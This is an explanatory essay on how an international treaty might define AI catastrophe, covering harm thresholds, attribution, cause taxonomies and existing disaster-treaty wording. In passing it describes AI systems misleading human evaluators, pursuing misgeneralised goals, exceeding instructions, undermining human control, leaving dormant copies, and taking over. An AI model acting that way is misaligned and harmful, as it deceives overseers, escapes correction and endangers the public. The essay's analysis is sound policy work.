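# Defining AI Catastrophe in an International Treaty: Scope, Thresholds and Attribution

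## What a treaty needs from a definition of AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event that does very great harm and in which an advanced AI system played some part. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, including agents, which are programs that pursue long tasks with little human direction. A treaty on such events would require states to lower the chance of a catastrophe, warn one another when one begins, and perhaps take responsibility for the damage afterwards. Nobody can carry out or enforce these duties without knowing which events the treaty covers, so the treaty needs a definition, usually a sentence or two near the front of the text.

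The definition is hard to draft because there is no agreed size at which an ordinary disaster becomes a catastrophe. It may also take months to establish what part AI played, while some of the treaty's duties fall due within hours.

### The scale of a global catastrophe

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on global catastrophic risk, which also covers pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use the term for a risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", and they concede that it lacks a sharp definition. They consider a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, too small to count. One that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, counts even if some region of the world escapes it. They left the thousandfold range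 between these vague because a survey of risks did not need a cut-off.

Treaty drafters have less room to leave the threshold vague. An event that killed 400,000 people would fall in the range where the definition is unclear, and a government that would have to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors would have every reason to argue that the event was too small. A rough range can also turn into a single threshold when others restate it. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, restated the scale as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage and upwards, leaving out the unclear range.

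Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) set a far higher threshold in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. Their working threshold is the loss of at least 10 percent of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, or a change in humanity's future course from which it could still recover. They call the 10 percent figure arbitrary and cite another threshold of 25 percent together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

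Which disasters count as global catastrophes depends on whether the threshold is 10 million deaths or 10 percent of the world's population. The influenza of 1918, which killed perhaps 3 to 6 percent of the world's population, meets the older threshold of 10 million but not the percentage one. COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, so it may meet the older threshold, but its toll is only about 0.1 percent of humanity. Stauffer and colleagues report that critics of the percentage threshold also object that it doesn't specify a period for counting deaths. The period matters because in many kinds of disaster much of the damage comes later, through the disruption of social order.

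In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which appears in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the US Congress defined global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold, as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The wording in an earlier bill was "harm, set back, or destroy", according to the summary in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Omitting "destroy" changes little, since whatever destroys civilization also harms it. The Act's list of example threats includes supervolcanoes and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", a phrase that covers AI without naming it and applies equally to deliberate and accidental harm.

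Existential risk is the extreme end of the same range. Bostrom and Cirkovic define it as a risk that threatens to extinguish Earth-originating intelligent life or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. In the Act, Congress limited the term to human extinction. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever escape would therefore be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition, but only a global one under the Act.

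For a treaty, the main difference between an existential catastrophe and a large disaster that most people survive is timing. Rules about existential risk can only work beforehand, because extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, no government to notify and no court to hear a case. If the loss is permanent but falls short of extinction, the people living through it may not know that it is permanent. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define such a catastrophe *ex ante*, by what an event did to humanity's prospects at the time, or *ex post*, by how things turned out. A treaty body could hardly wait for the *ex post* answer. In practice, clauses on warning and responsibility will concern large disasters that most people survive.

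### Risk, hazard, event and harm

A legal text must distinguish between hazard, risk, event and harm, which discussions of AI catastrophe often conflate. Stauffer and colleagues define a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. Baum gives the usual formula for risk, probability multiplied by magnitude. An event is something that happens at a particular time and place. Harm is the loss that results.

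An AI agent that can break into computer networks is a hazard when it is operating. The risk is the chance that it disables hospitals, weighted by how bad that would be. If forty hospitals lose their records one night, that loss is the event, and the deaths of patients who go without treatment as a result are the harm.

The amount of harm also depends on what disaster specialists call exposure (who and what is in the hazard's path) and vulnerability (how easily they suffer damage). A computer failure that might delay a hospital with paper backups by an hour could kill patients at one without them. A threshold based on deaths therefore reflects the victims' defences as well as the AI system's power, and a state facing a claim for damages would probably argue this. Bostrom and Cirkovic make a similar point about earthquakes, which they say would do little damage if everyone lived in tents.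 They argue that the risk depends largely on where and how people build.

Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts on a UN list of 302 hazards and picked out ten that could escalate to a global catastrophe. AI is not among the ten. The briefing note treats it, like climate change, as a transformative process that can create, modify or amplify other hazards. If that is right, a catastrophe involving AI may at first look like an epidemic, a blackout or a war, with no obvious sign that an AI treaty is relevant.

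### Three jobs for one definition

A treaty's definition of AI catastrophe determines what the parties must prevent, triggers notification and response, and limits what they can be held responsible for afterwards. Different people apply the definition for each of these purposes, at different times and with very different amounts of information.

A treaty first needs a definition for prevention, before anything has happened. Regulators have to consider possible events, including unlikely ones, so a broad definition helps. The US Act, a mild example, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic and existential risk every ten years, with expert estimates for the next thirty years and a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones. The department has published its first assessment, as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks*. Loose wording does little damage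 there because the Act produces only a report. It would do more damage in a treaty that licensed AI developers or capped the size of their systems, because every extra activity the definition covered would add a burden, and some states would refuse to sign.

A duty to prevent catastrophe also has to depend on what people know when they act. Bostrom and Cirkovic give the example of a cave that may hold a lion. Staying out is reasonable even if the cave turns out to be empty. The definition should likewise allow that a state may have been right to restrict a dangerous AI project even if no catastrophe followed.

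The official on duty must decide whether to notify other states, perhaps at night and with little information, so the test for notification should be broad and easy to meet early. A threshold based on confirmed deaths would be met too late for a warning to help other states disconnect their own systems. A false alarm does less harm than a missed warning, but it still does some. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, remarks in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that such a channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. A very broad trigger would make that harder, because it would oblige each government to tell its rival a great deal.

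At their September 2026 summit, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for incidents, but their announcements used different terms. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House document does not specify which kinds of incident call for using the channel, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) observed. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but that description provides no test for which incidents are serious.

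The specialists who spoke to VOA would fill the gap in different ways. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected the two governments to look for serious physical or economic harm, for example from an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson sorted incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks. Officials could apply Triolo's test before anyone got hurt, because it depends on the agent's conduct. They could apply Chan's only after damage had occurred, and Sisson's only once they had some idea of why the system acted as it did. If both of Sisson's groups require a warning, however, officials could issue it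 before classifying the incident.

The last step is assigning responsibility. Months or years after the event, a tribunal or a conference of the parties decides who must pay, submit to inspection or accept sanctions. The accused state will contest the wording, so the test has to be narrow and provable. Bostrom and Cirkovic mention a World Economic Forum survey definition that would fail this test. It described a risk of chronic disease in rich countries partly as obesity, diabetes and heart disease becoming widespread and healthcare costs increasing. Those diseases were already widespread, and the survey gave no figure for costs, so it might be impossible to judge even in hindsight whether the risk had come true. A claimant would have much the same difficulty proving that an event "significantly set back" civilization.

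These purposes conflict if one definition has to serve them all. A government will worry that warning its neighbours of an "AI catastrophe" admits liability for one, so it will delay the warning. Widening the definition to get earlier warnings increases that worry, but narrowing it to make liability acceptable also delays warnings.

Drafters can avoid part of this problem by using a separate term for each purpose, as the US Act already does for two of them. The duty to assess uses the global definition. The duty to prepare a response uses "catastrophic incident", which PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security* defines as "any natural or man-made disaster" that brings extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area. This second definition doesn't require global scale or a particular cause. Neither duty depends on who was to blame, and a domestic planning law could omit that question.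 States negotiating a treaty may want to omit it too, but then the treaty will not establish who is responsible for the damage.

### Four pathways and the three questions in "attribution"

An AI catastrophe can come about through several pathways. Misuse is the intentional use of AI by a person or state to cause harm. An accident is unintended harm caused by a fault or error in building, testing or using a system. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that a system's makers neither specified nor foresaw. In systemic interaction, many systems, people or institutions interact to cause harm that can't be traced to a single failure. Scholars disagree about the boundaries between these pathways, and a single event can involve more than one.

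Suppose the electricity fails across several countries in January and thousands of people die of cold. By morning everyone knows about it. When officials say they must "attribute" the event, they may mean any of three things.

- Did AI contribute? The grid operators may have used AI agents to balance supply and demand, but a storm was also blowing. Engineers would need the agents' logs and a reconstruction of what the grid would have done without them.
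- By which pathway did it contribute? An intruder may have directed the agents, an operator may have configured them wrongly, or the agents of several companies may have reacted to one another until the whole network tripped.
- Who answers for it? This is a question of law. It depends on whose conduct counts as the act of a state, and on whether a state took reasonable care over companies on its territory.

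The first two questions concern causal attribution, which is a matter of fact. The third includes legal attribution, the rule by which conduct counts as the act of a particular state. Answering one question does not answer the next. Engineers may establish within a week that the agents opened the circuit breakers but still not know a year later whether someone told them to. They may trace an intrusion to a criminal group in a particular country without showing that its government was involved. A treaty that requires parties to act "once an incident is attributed to AI", without specifying which kind of attribution it means, lets each party choose which question must be answered before it acts.

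### Naming causes or leaving them out

A cause-specific definition covers an event only if it came about in a listed way, such as through the deliberate use of an AI system as a weapon. States know what they have agreed to, and somebody can usually be fairly held responsible for the listed conduct. But nobody can apply the definition until the cause is known. In the blackout case, the treaty could not be applied during the weeks when states most needed to share logs and admit investigators, and a government that wanted to avoid scrutiny could prolong the delay by withholding evidence.

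Lists of causes also leave gaps, because causes combine. Bostrom and Cirkovic divided their book into risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts, but warned that assigning a risk to one of these groups is often fairly arbitrary. Wind and rain affect how many people a nuclear bomb kills. Drought once caused most famines, but famine now tends to result from war, market failure and social breakdown. If a criminal releases an AI agent and it does far more than the criminal wanted, the case is as much one of emergent behaviour as of misuse.

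A cause-neutral definition depends only on an event's effects. It can be applied on the first day of a disaster, before anyone knows the cause, and it cannot fail because a drafter forgot a pathway. Taken literally, though, it has no connection with AI, so an earthquake would meet it. The drafters must therefore add a link to AI, and a loose phrase such as "involving an AI system" may cover every disaster in which a computer was used. Grid operators, hospitals, airlines and weather services all run software that someone could call AI, so a flood would qualify if an AI model had produced the forecast.

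Much therefore depends on the words that link the AI system to the harm. "Caused" is the strictest of the common choices, and in a disaster with several causes it lets a party argue that something else was the real cause. "Materially contributed to" allows for several causes but still requires an investigation. "Involved" requires almost no investigation but excludes almost nothing. A duty to warn could apply on reasonable suspicion that AI was involved, because an official can form that suspicion overnight. A duty to compensate would require more than suspicion of involvement, since no state is likely to agree to pay damages merely because one of its companies' systems was running during a blackout.

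## Theory: how AI catastrophes are sorted by cause

Most drafters of a treaty that lists causes would turn to the research literature for their list. Researchers have sorted AI risks by cause for at least a decade without agreeing on a scheme. Some sort by the last thing that went wrong, some by who was responsible, and others by whether anyone expected the harm, so one disaster can fall under a different heading in each scheme. Under a cause-specific treaty, the choice of scheme could determine whether a government has any obligations.

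### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers on AI policy in the late 2010s usually divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in an unintended way. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology.

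The European railway system before the First World War may show how a technology can contribute to a catastrophe without misuse or malfunction. On one reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables helped to widen the war by forcing governments to mobilize fast and completely or not at all. An AI version could begin with software that lets one state track a rival's missiles and submarines. The rival, afraid of losing its power to retaliate, might strike first in a crisis, and the fighting might involve no AI system. Investigators who examined the weapons would then find nothing for an AI treaty to apply to. Even a treaty that used "involved", the loosest of the usual causal links, might not cover that war.

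Accidents can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car was in a fatal crash in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

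So it is better to ask whether an event also had structural causes than to put structural catastrophes in a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* likewise treats structural risks as overlapping with misuse and accidents, and warns that a category reserved for cases where structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a rough test, under which the cause is structural if changing one person's or one system's behaviour would not have lowered the risk much. A treaty body could use that test, but it depends on what would have happened otherwise, and a government with something to lose could dispute that for years.

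Negligence also fits poorly into the division between accident and misuse. A commenter on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* interprets it as saying that much of the existential risk may come from events that nobody intended but that somebody's negligence allowed, which would fall between the two categories. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah remarks that "accident" can still carry blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. Using a label meant to describe how a catastrophe happened can therefore prejudge who is responsible, which would matter to a government whose leading AI company had just caused one.

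### Sorting by accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) explicitly bases its classification on accountability. It sorts risks by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were united, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from fault-tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from an outcome they want to avoid and work backwards through its possible causes until they have covered every case. Critch and Russell acknowledge that covering every case is not enough to make a classification useful, since sorting disasters by whether they fell on a prime-numbered day of the month would also do so.

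Their tree has six types:

- diffusion of responsibility, where no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology that does the harm
- impacts "bigger than expected", as when a company's test collection of artificial hate speech leaks onto the internet
- impacts "worse than expected", as when an email assistant that learns from users' approval gradually teaches them to distrust one another
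- willful indifference, where the creators do not care about the moral consequences
- criminal weaponization
- state weaponization

All of these types except diffusion of responsibility depend on what the technology's creators intended. Critch and Russell added the diffuse type partly to cover cases where several groups build interacting systems for different purposes, so "the creator's intent" may not exist. They fault an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for assuming a single intention.

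The scheme would suit a tribunal better than an official responding during a disaster, since it depends on what people knew and why they acted. Even a tribunal might be unable to establish those facts. In one of Critch and Russell's fictional stories, employees suspect that their company's automated testing harms its users, and one of them arranges an outside audit. The system is too opaque for the auditors to reach a conclusion, so they find no fault and the harm continues. A treaty that covered willful indifference but not honest error would run into the same difficulty when the party under investigation was a government. The types are also less distinct than a tree diagram suggests. For example, Critch and Russell place Microsoft's chatbot Tay under "worse than expected" or perhaps criminal weaponization.

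### What the counts in the MIT repository show

The largest attempt to combine these schemes is the AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers at MIT and elsewhere maintain. The latest edition, described in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. The researchers found enough detail in 1,480 of them to code the cause by entity (who or what caused the harm), intent and timing.

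| What the researchers coded | Result |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, the rest unclear |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

These figures count descriptions in the literature and don't measure how likely or severe each risk is. They show how often experts leave the cause open, even when writing about hypothetical events without time pressure. About three in ten of the coded risks have no clear intent. A fifth have no clear human or AI cause, either because the source was vague or because the risk arises from people and AI acting together. Slattery and colleagues concede that assigning each risk to either people or AI is a simplification, since many risks come from the interaction between them.

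A treaty that covers "intentional harm" has to specify whose intention it means. Under the MIT scheme, a harm is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether a person or an AI system is pursuing it. An agent that shuts down a hospital's network as an expected step towards finishing its task would count as an intentional AI cause, even if no human involved wanted the shutdown. Critch and Russell apply "deliberate" to the people behind the technology, so they would class the same event as unintended.

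Small changes in wording also matter. Slattery and colleagues' paper includes human-AI interaction in its definition of "other", while the project's public web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines the label only as "some other reason or ambiguous". The researchers have not yet tested whether independent users would put new risks in the same categories. Two governments arguing over compensation would almost certainly disagree about the category, since even neutral coders might.

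### Profiles instead of boxes

One way round the problem is to describe each risk along several scales. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven:

- intent: whether somebody meant the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeded at something harmful or failed at something useful
- entity: whether a human, an AI or both acted
- polarity: whether one agent or several acted
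- linearity: whether the harm followed a straight path or came through feedback and cascades
- reach: whether it fell on those involved or on outsiders
- order: whether it was a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

An AI-assisted biological attack is intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear and first-order. A war that grows out of a race to build AI is unintentional, non-linear and second-order.

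Chin then traces a pathway for each risk from hazard to event to consequence. In the biological case, the hazard is a design tool, which a malicious actor uses to produce and release an agent, and people die. The steps show where somebody could have intervened. But two of his six cases fit this sequence poorly. Environmental damage from data centres accumulates without a single triggering event, and in the geopolitical case almost any event could start the war. A treaty that requires an identifiable "event" would be hard to apply to either.

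Profiles still depend on judgement. Chin describes gradual loss of control as variable in competency and order, but the summary table in the same paper lists it as competent and first-order. He acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. They would work well as fields on an incident report form, where investigators can enter "unknown" and revise it, but badly as conditions for the treaty to apply.

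The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest thing to an internationally shared list. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, although neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy. The three categories follow different principles, since malicious use concerns motive, malfunctions concern the system, and systemic risks concern how widely people deploy AI. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. If a treaty used the phrase without defining it, the parties could later disagree about which meaning applied.

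### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour arises because developers train AI systems on examples and feedback rather than programming their behaviour line by line. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that results. A model may then acquire goals that conflict with what its developers wanted, which researchers call misalignment.

An AI system can end up pursuing a goal its developers did not intend in at least two ways. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. A model may also learn the wrong general lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they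 moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

No engineer in the coin experiment made an error in the usual sense. The training worked, and the agent learned something that fitted every example it had seen. If a treaty defined an accident as harm from a "fault", a developer could argue that there was no fault. To cover such cases, a treaty needs either a separate heading for emergent behaviour or a definition that does not depend on fault.

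### Many systems acting on one another

Systemic interaction doesn't require a misaligned system. In an example from Critch and Russell, a million copies of a chatbot each persuade one person to take a lunch break in Central Park at the same time, and the park becomes terribly crowded. Each copy's advice would have been fine on its own, so someone checking any single conversation would find nothing wrong.

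The MIT repository separates two sources of multi-agent failures. Incentives can lead agents into conflict with one another or into collusion against everyone else, and the structure of the network that connects them can let a small failure cascade or open new security weaknesses. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds the problem of speed. Agents may interact faster than people can supervise them, or compete automatically for electricity or money until they exhaust a supply that everyone needs. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks in only 7 percent of the frameworks they reviewed, so a treaty list copied from the literature would probably omit them.

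The standard example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour. Critch and Russell cite it as a case of diffusion of responsibility, because trading algorithms from many companies interacted to produce the fall. Chin gives a more specific account, in which investigators traced the decline to one very large order to sell stock-index contracts, followed by selling from high-speed algorithms. The two accounts are compatible, but in a dispute, a company accused of causing the crash would stress the interaction, while its accuser would stress the order. Showing that the order started the crash does not establish that whoever placed it should answer for all the resulting harm.

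### Catastrophes without a date

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, where an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risk, where smaller disruptions build up to it. Chin, who draws on this distinction, describes how these disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers catastrophe. Similarly, a shift to automated trading over several years made the flash crash possible, though the market fell within minutes.

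Some accumulative accounts involve no crash. In gradual disempowerment, a scenario Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025, people lose influence as AI takes over the work that societies used to need them for. In Chin's version, businesses adopt AI systems that are good at many tasks, people lose their jobs, and eventually many cannot afford basic necessities and humans lose their autonomy. Gruetzemacher emphasizes dependence. After relying on AI for a long time, people may lose survival skills and control of infrastructure, or be unable to agree to switch the systems off.

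Critch and Russell's longest story follows a similar course. Competing companies automate their management because those that hesitate fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another until they form a "production web" that no longer needs human customers or workers. Living standards rise for years. By the time people are certain that the web is working against them, they depend on it for basic needs, and it is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Nobody in the story misuses anything, and the catastrophe has no definite start date.

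An effects threshold alone would not bring gradual disempowerment under a treaty in time to help, because the process might kill nobody until very late and officials would have no incident to report. A list of causes would not help much either, since every step is a lawful business decision. To address gradual disempowerment, states would need other duties, such as regularly assessing whether people could still shut the systems down. Critch and Russell propose something close to this when they call for institutions to watch over the "algorithmic economy". Including gradual disempowerment in the definition of an incident would make that definition too vague for officials to know when to use a hotline.

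### Loss of control as both cause and outcome

"Loss of control" appears in most lists of AI catastrophes, but writers define it differently. In their report, Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". Gruetzemacher quotes a different wording from the same report, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The second wording would make a poor trigger for a treaty, because the cost of recovery might remain unknown for months, whereas an official could judge within a day whether there was a clear path back.

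Gruetzemacher prefers the strict wording because he is concerned only with catastrophic and existential cases. He notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition, and that other recent frameworks explicitly or implicitly use broader ones. These frameworks include two 2025 proposals, one from RAND, a US research institute, that focuses on emergency preparedness, and one from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, that includes a taxonomy of incidents. As with "catastrophe", a broad definition suits early warnings, such as a warning that an agent has escaped supervision but its operators expect to recover it. Extreme measures, such as shutting down power or communications, call for a narrow definition. Gruetzemacher considers such measures for the worst cases.

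Changing the threshold would not resolve a deeper ambiguity about whether loss of control is a cause of harm or the harm itself. Bengio and colleagues classify it under malfunctions, which makes it a kind of cause, but they define it as a state of affairs. Chin describes a sudden and a gradual version. In the sudden version, a superintelligent system acts on its own and humans become extinct. Humans lose control early on, and this explains the harm. In the gradual version, AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy as a result, so the loss is itself the harm.

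A treaty on "catastrophes resulting from loss of control" would cover Chin's sudden case, but a party could argue that it excludes the gradual one, in which the loss of control can itself be the catastrophe. If the treaty instead said "catastrophes including loss of control", a party could read it to cover an escaped agent that harmed nobody. Drafters can avoid both readings by describing the situation they mean, such as "an AI system that its operator is unable to stop", and stating separately how much harm must follow.

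### A stolen model

An invented case can test the categories. A thief copies an unreleased AI model from its developer's servers and tells it to lock one hospital group's billing records for ransom. The model finds that the group shares a software supplier with hospitals in nine countries. It breaks into the supplier and disables every customer's backups, which the thief never asked for. Security programs at hospitals, ambulance services and telephone companies detect the intrusion and disconnect their networks. Other programs misclassify each disconnection as part of the attack, so the shutdown spreads. By morning, emergency calls are failing in several countries, and over the following weeks 5,000 people die.

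| Scheme | The thief's theft and order | The model exceeds the order | The defences spread the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Structure |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal weaponization | "Bigger than expected" | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional | AI, intent disputed | Other, unintentional |
| Chin | Intentional, human | Entity is AI | Multi-agent, non-linear |
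| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction | Systemic risk, arguably |

Every scheme places the disaster under at least two headings. Every step was necessary for the full extent of the harm. Without the theft, there would have been no attack. If the model had followed its instructions, only one hospital group would have had billing problems. If the defences had been better coordinated, the damage would have been limited to the supplier's customers.

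Researchers can force each case into a single category. A decision tree assigns each case to one branch, and "The AI Risk Repository" (Slattery et al.) allows exactly one label each for entity, intent and timing, with "other" for cases that don't fit the main labels. These rules are reasonable for a database, but in a treaty the order of the branches would determine which cause takes priority, and "other" would either exclude the hardest cases or admit almost anything.

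Governments would exploit the choice without saying anything false. The thief's home state would say that the model disobeyed him and that its developer should have trained it better. The developer's state would blame the theft. States whose companies sold the security programs would say that the programs did what their buyers wanted.

The choice of cause also affects how many deaths count toward a treaty's threshold. Suppose 200 people died at hospitals that the model attacked directly and 4,800 died because of the spreading disconnections. Under a treaty that covers misuse above 1,000 deaths, the parties could dispute whether the 4,800 died from misuse, and whether the event met the effects threshold would depend on the answer.

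Even the moment when control was lost is uncertain. The developer lost control of the model when it was stolen, but the thief then had control. The model was outside everyone's control only once the thief could no longer stop it, and perhaps only he knows when that was.

### Why categories are still useful

The categories are still useful because prevention differs by pathway, and a state that prepared only for "AI catastrophe" in general would not know which measures to take. Against intentional harm, Chin recommends checking customers' identities and protecting models from theft. For unintentional harm, he recommends clearer accountability and analysis of why past incidents happened, and for multi-agent risks, mapping how the agents interact. Identity checks might have stopped the thief's accomplices from renting computers, but they would not have kept security programs from reacting badly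 to one another.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that a single company or country can do something about many accidents, but when competition pushes everyone towards risky choices, the most effective remedy, and sometimes the only one, is for them to change their behaviour together. This is a reason to keep structural causes within a treaty's preventive duties, even though they are the hardest to write into a definition.

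The appropriate response can also depend on the cause. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control through systemic causes. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, similar to trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, because disconnecting the systems should stop the problem. An adversarial system adapts, so authorities would need to deliberately control and escalate their measures. It might also leave dormant copies that would restart the crisis if the network were restored too soon.

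A mistake in either direction would have serious consequences, but Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, the stages at which responders would learn which type they faced. He accepts that the types can overlap. In the stolen-model case, responders would want to stop the chain of disconnections and search for copies of the model at the same time. Plans they could combine would serve them better than a rule that made them choose a category first.

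Any list of causes will also be incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how their systems might fail. This isn't possible for the most advanced AI systems, which people use for almost anything in open-ended settings. The paper also describes how engineers build a fault tree. They first define a "top event", such as damage to a reactor core, and then work out its possible causes. A treaty could follow the same order. It would define the event by its effects and a modest link to AI, then list the possible causes that states must prepare for, adding new ones as experience reveals them.

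### How forecasters handle the cause

Organizers of forecasting competitions face a small version of the drafters' problem, because someone eventually has to decide whether a prediction came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years and asked participants how likely AI was to cause one. The wording of the question is still useful to drafters, although the answers predate today's systems and are now mainly of historical interest.

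The test counts deaths over five years, which supplies the counting period that critics found missing from the 10 percent threshold in the UN briefing note. An evaluator can add up those deaths without knowing anything about AI. However, the test excludes slow processes, and gradual disempowerment could run its whole course without meeting it in any five-year window. The stolen-model disaster would also fall short, by hundreds of millions of deaths.

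After counting the deaths, the evaluator still has to decide whether AI caused them, which is difficult when AI is only one of several causes. Suppose AI made a state's submarines easy to find, and this started a nuclear war that killed 10 percent of humanity. Some judges would attribute the deaths to AI and others to nuclear weapons. Under a rule that counts every contributing cause, the deaths would be attributed to both. A forecasting question only needs a rule that one panel applies consistently, and participants lose a few points if the panel rules badly. The parties to a treaty would apply the rule to themselves, with inspections or compensation at stake, so the treaty has to specify in advance which duties apply when AI is only a partial cause.

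## Treaty texts: how existing agreements define disasters, accidents and weapons

States have already defined several kinds of disaster whose cause may be unclear at first, including epidemics, chemical leaks and nuclear accidents. Some drafters defined the event by its effects, others by the purpose of the people behind it, and others by the activity it came from together with harm across a border. Under the main agreement on epidemics, governments work through a set of questions and an official then decides. The drafters were not thinking of AI, and each definition would cover some of the four AI pathways (misuse, accident, emergent behaviour and systemic interaction) better than others.

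### Defining a disaster by its effects

The Tampere Convention of 1998 makes it easier to bring telephones, radios and satellite links into a disaster area. It defines a disaster as "a serious disruption of the functioning of society" that poses a "significant, widespread threat" to life, health, property or the environment. The definition covers disruptions "whether caused by accident, nature or human activity", and whether they develop suddenly or through long-term processes (*Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation*, Irish Treaty Series, 2008).

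An AI treaty with this wording would cover misuse, accidents and systemic interaction from the first day, because nobody would need to know the cause. Whether it would cover emergent behaviour is less certain. If an AI agent did something its makers did not specify or foresee, a reluctant government could argue that the cause was not an accident, nature or human activity. A tribunal would probably answer that building and running the agent were human activities. Drafters can avoid the argument by leaving out the list of causes.

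The broad definition places little burden on states, because a government that needs equipment asks for it and the other parties decide whether to help. The 2007 Red Cross guidelines on disaster relief, listed in a United Nations (2008) table of definitions, use almost the same words but add "excluding armed conflict".

A stricter version appears in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that drafts rules for states to consider. It defined a disaster as "a calamitous event or series of events" that results in at least one of four outcomes:

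- widespread loss of life
- great human suffering and distress
- mass displacement
- large-scale material or environmental damage

The outcome must in turn seriously disrupt the functioning of society. The Tampere Convention instead defines the disruption itself as the disaster. The Commission knew that relief organizations preferred that definition, but it returned to the older idea of a disaster as a specific event because it wanted a more precise legal test.

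The definition therefore requires the event to cause the outcome and the outcome to cause the disruption. A severe mid-ocean earthquake that harms nobody does not meet the first requirement. An event that destroyed a great deal of property but left society working would not meet the second.

Neither step concerns what caused the event. The Commission did not specify an origin because disasters often have a complex mix of natural and human causes. An AI treaty would need a further step linking the event to an AI system, and only that step would require evidence about AI.

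Two details of the Commission's commentary would be useful for an AI treaty. The phrase "series of events" covers small disasters that meet the threshold only when taken together. This could describe a year of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, though someone would still have to decide that the attacks belonged together. The requirement of serious disruption also includes the potential for it, so the rules still apply to an event that a state handles well. For example, a government could not claim that nothing reportable had happened merely because its hospitals had paper backups.

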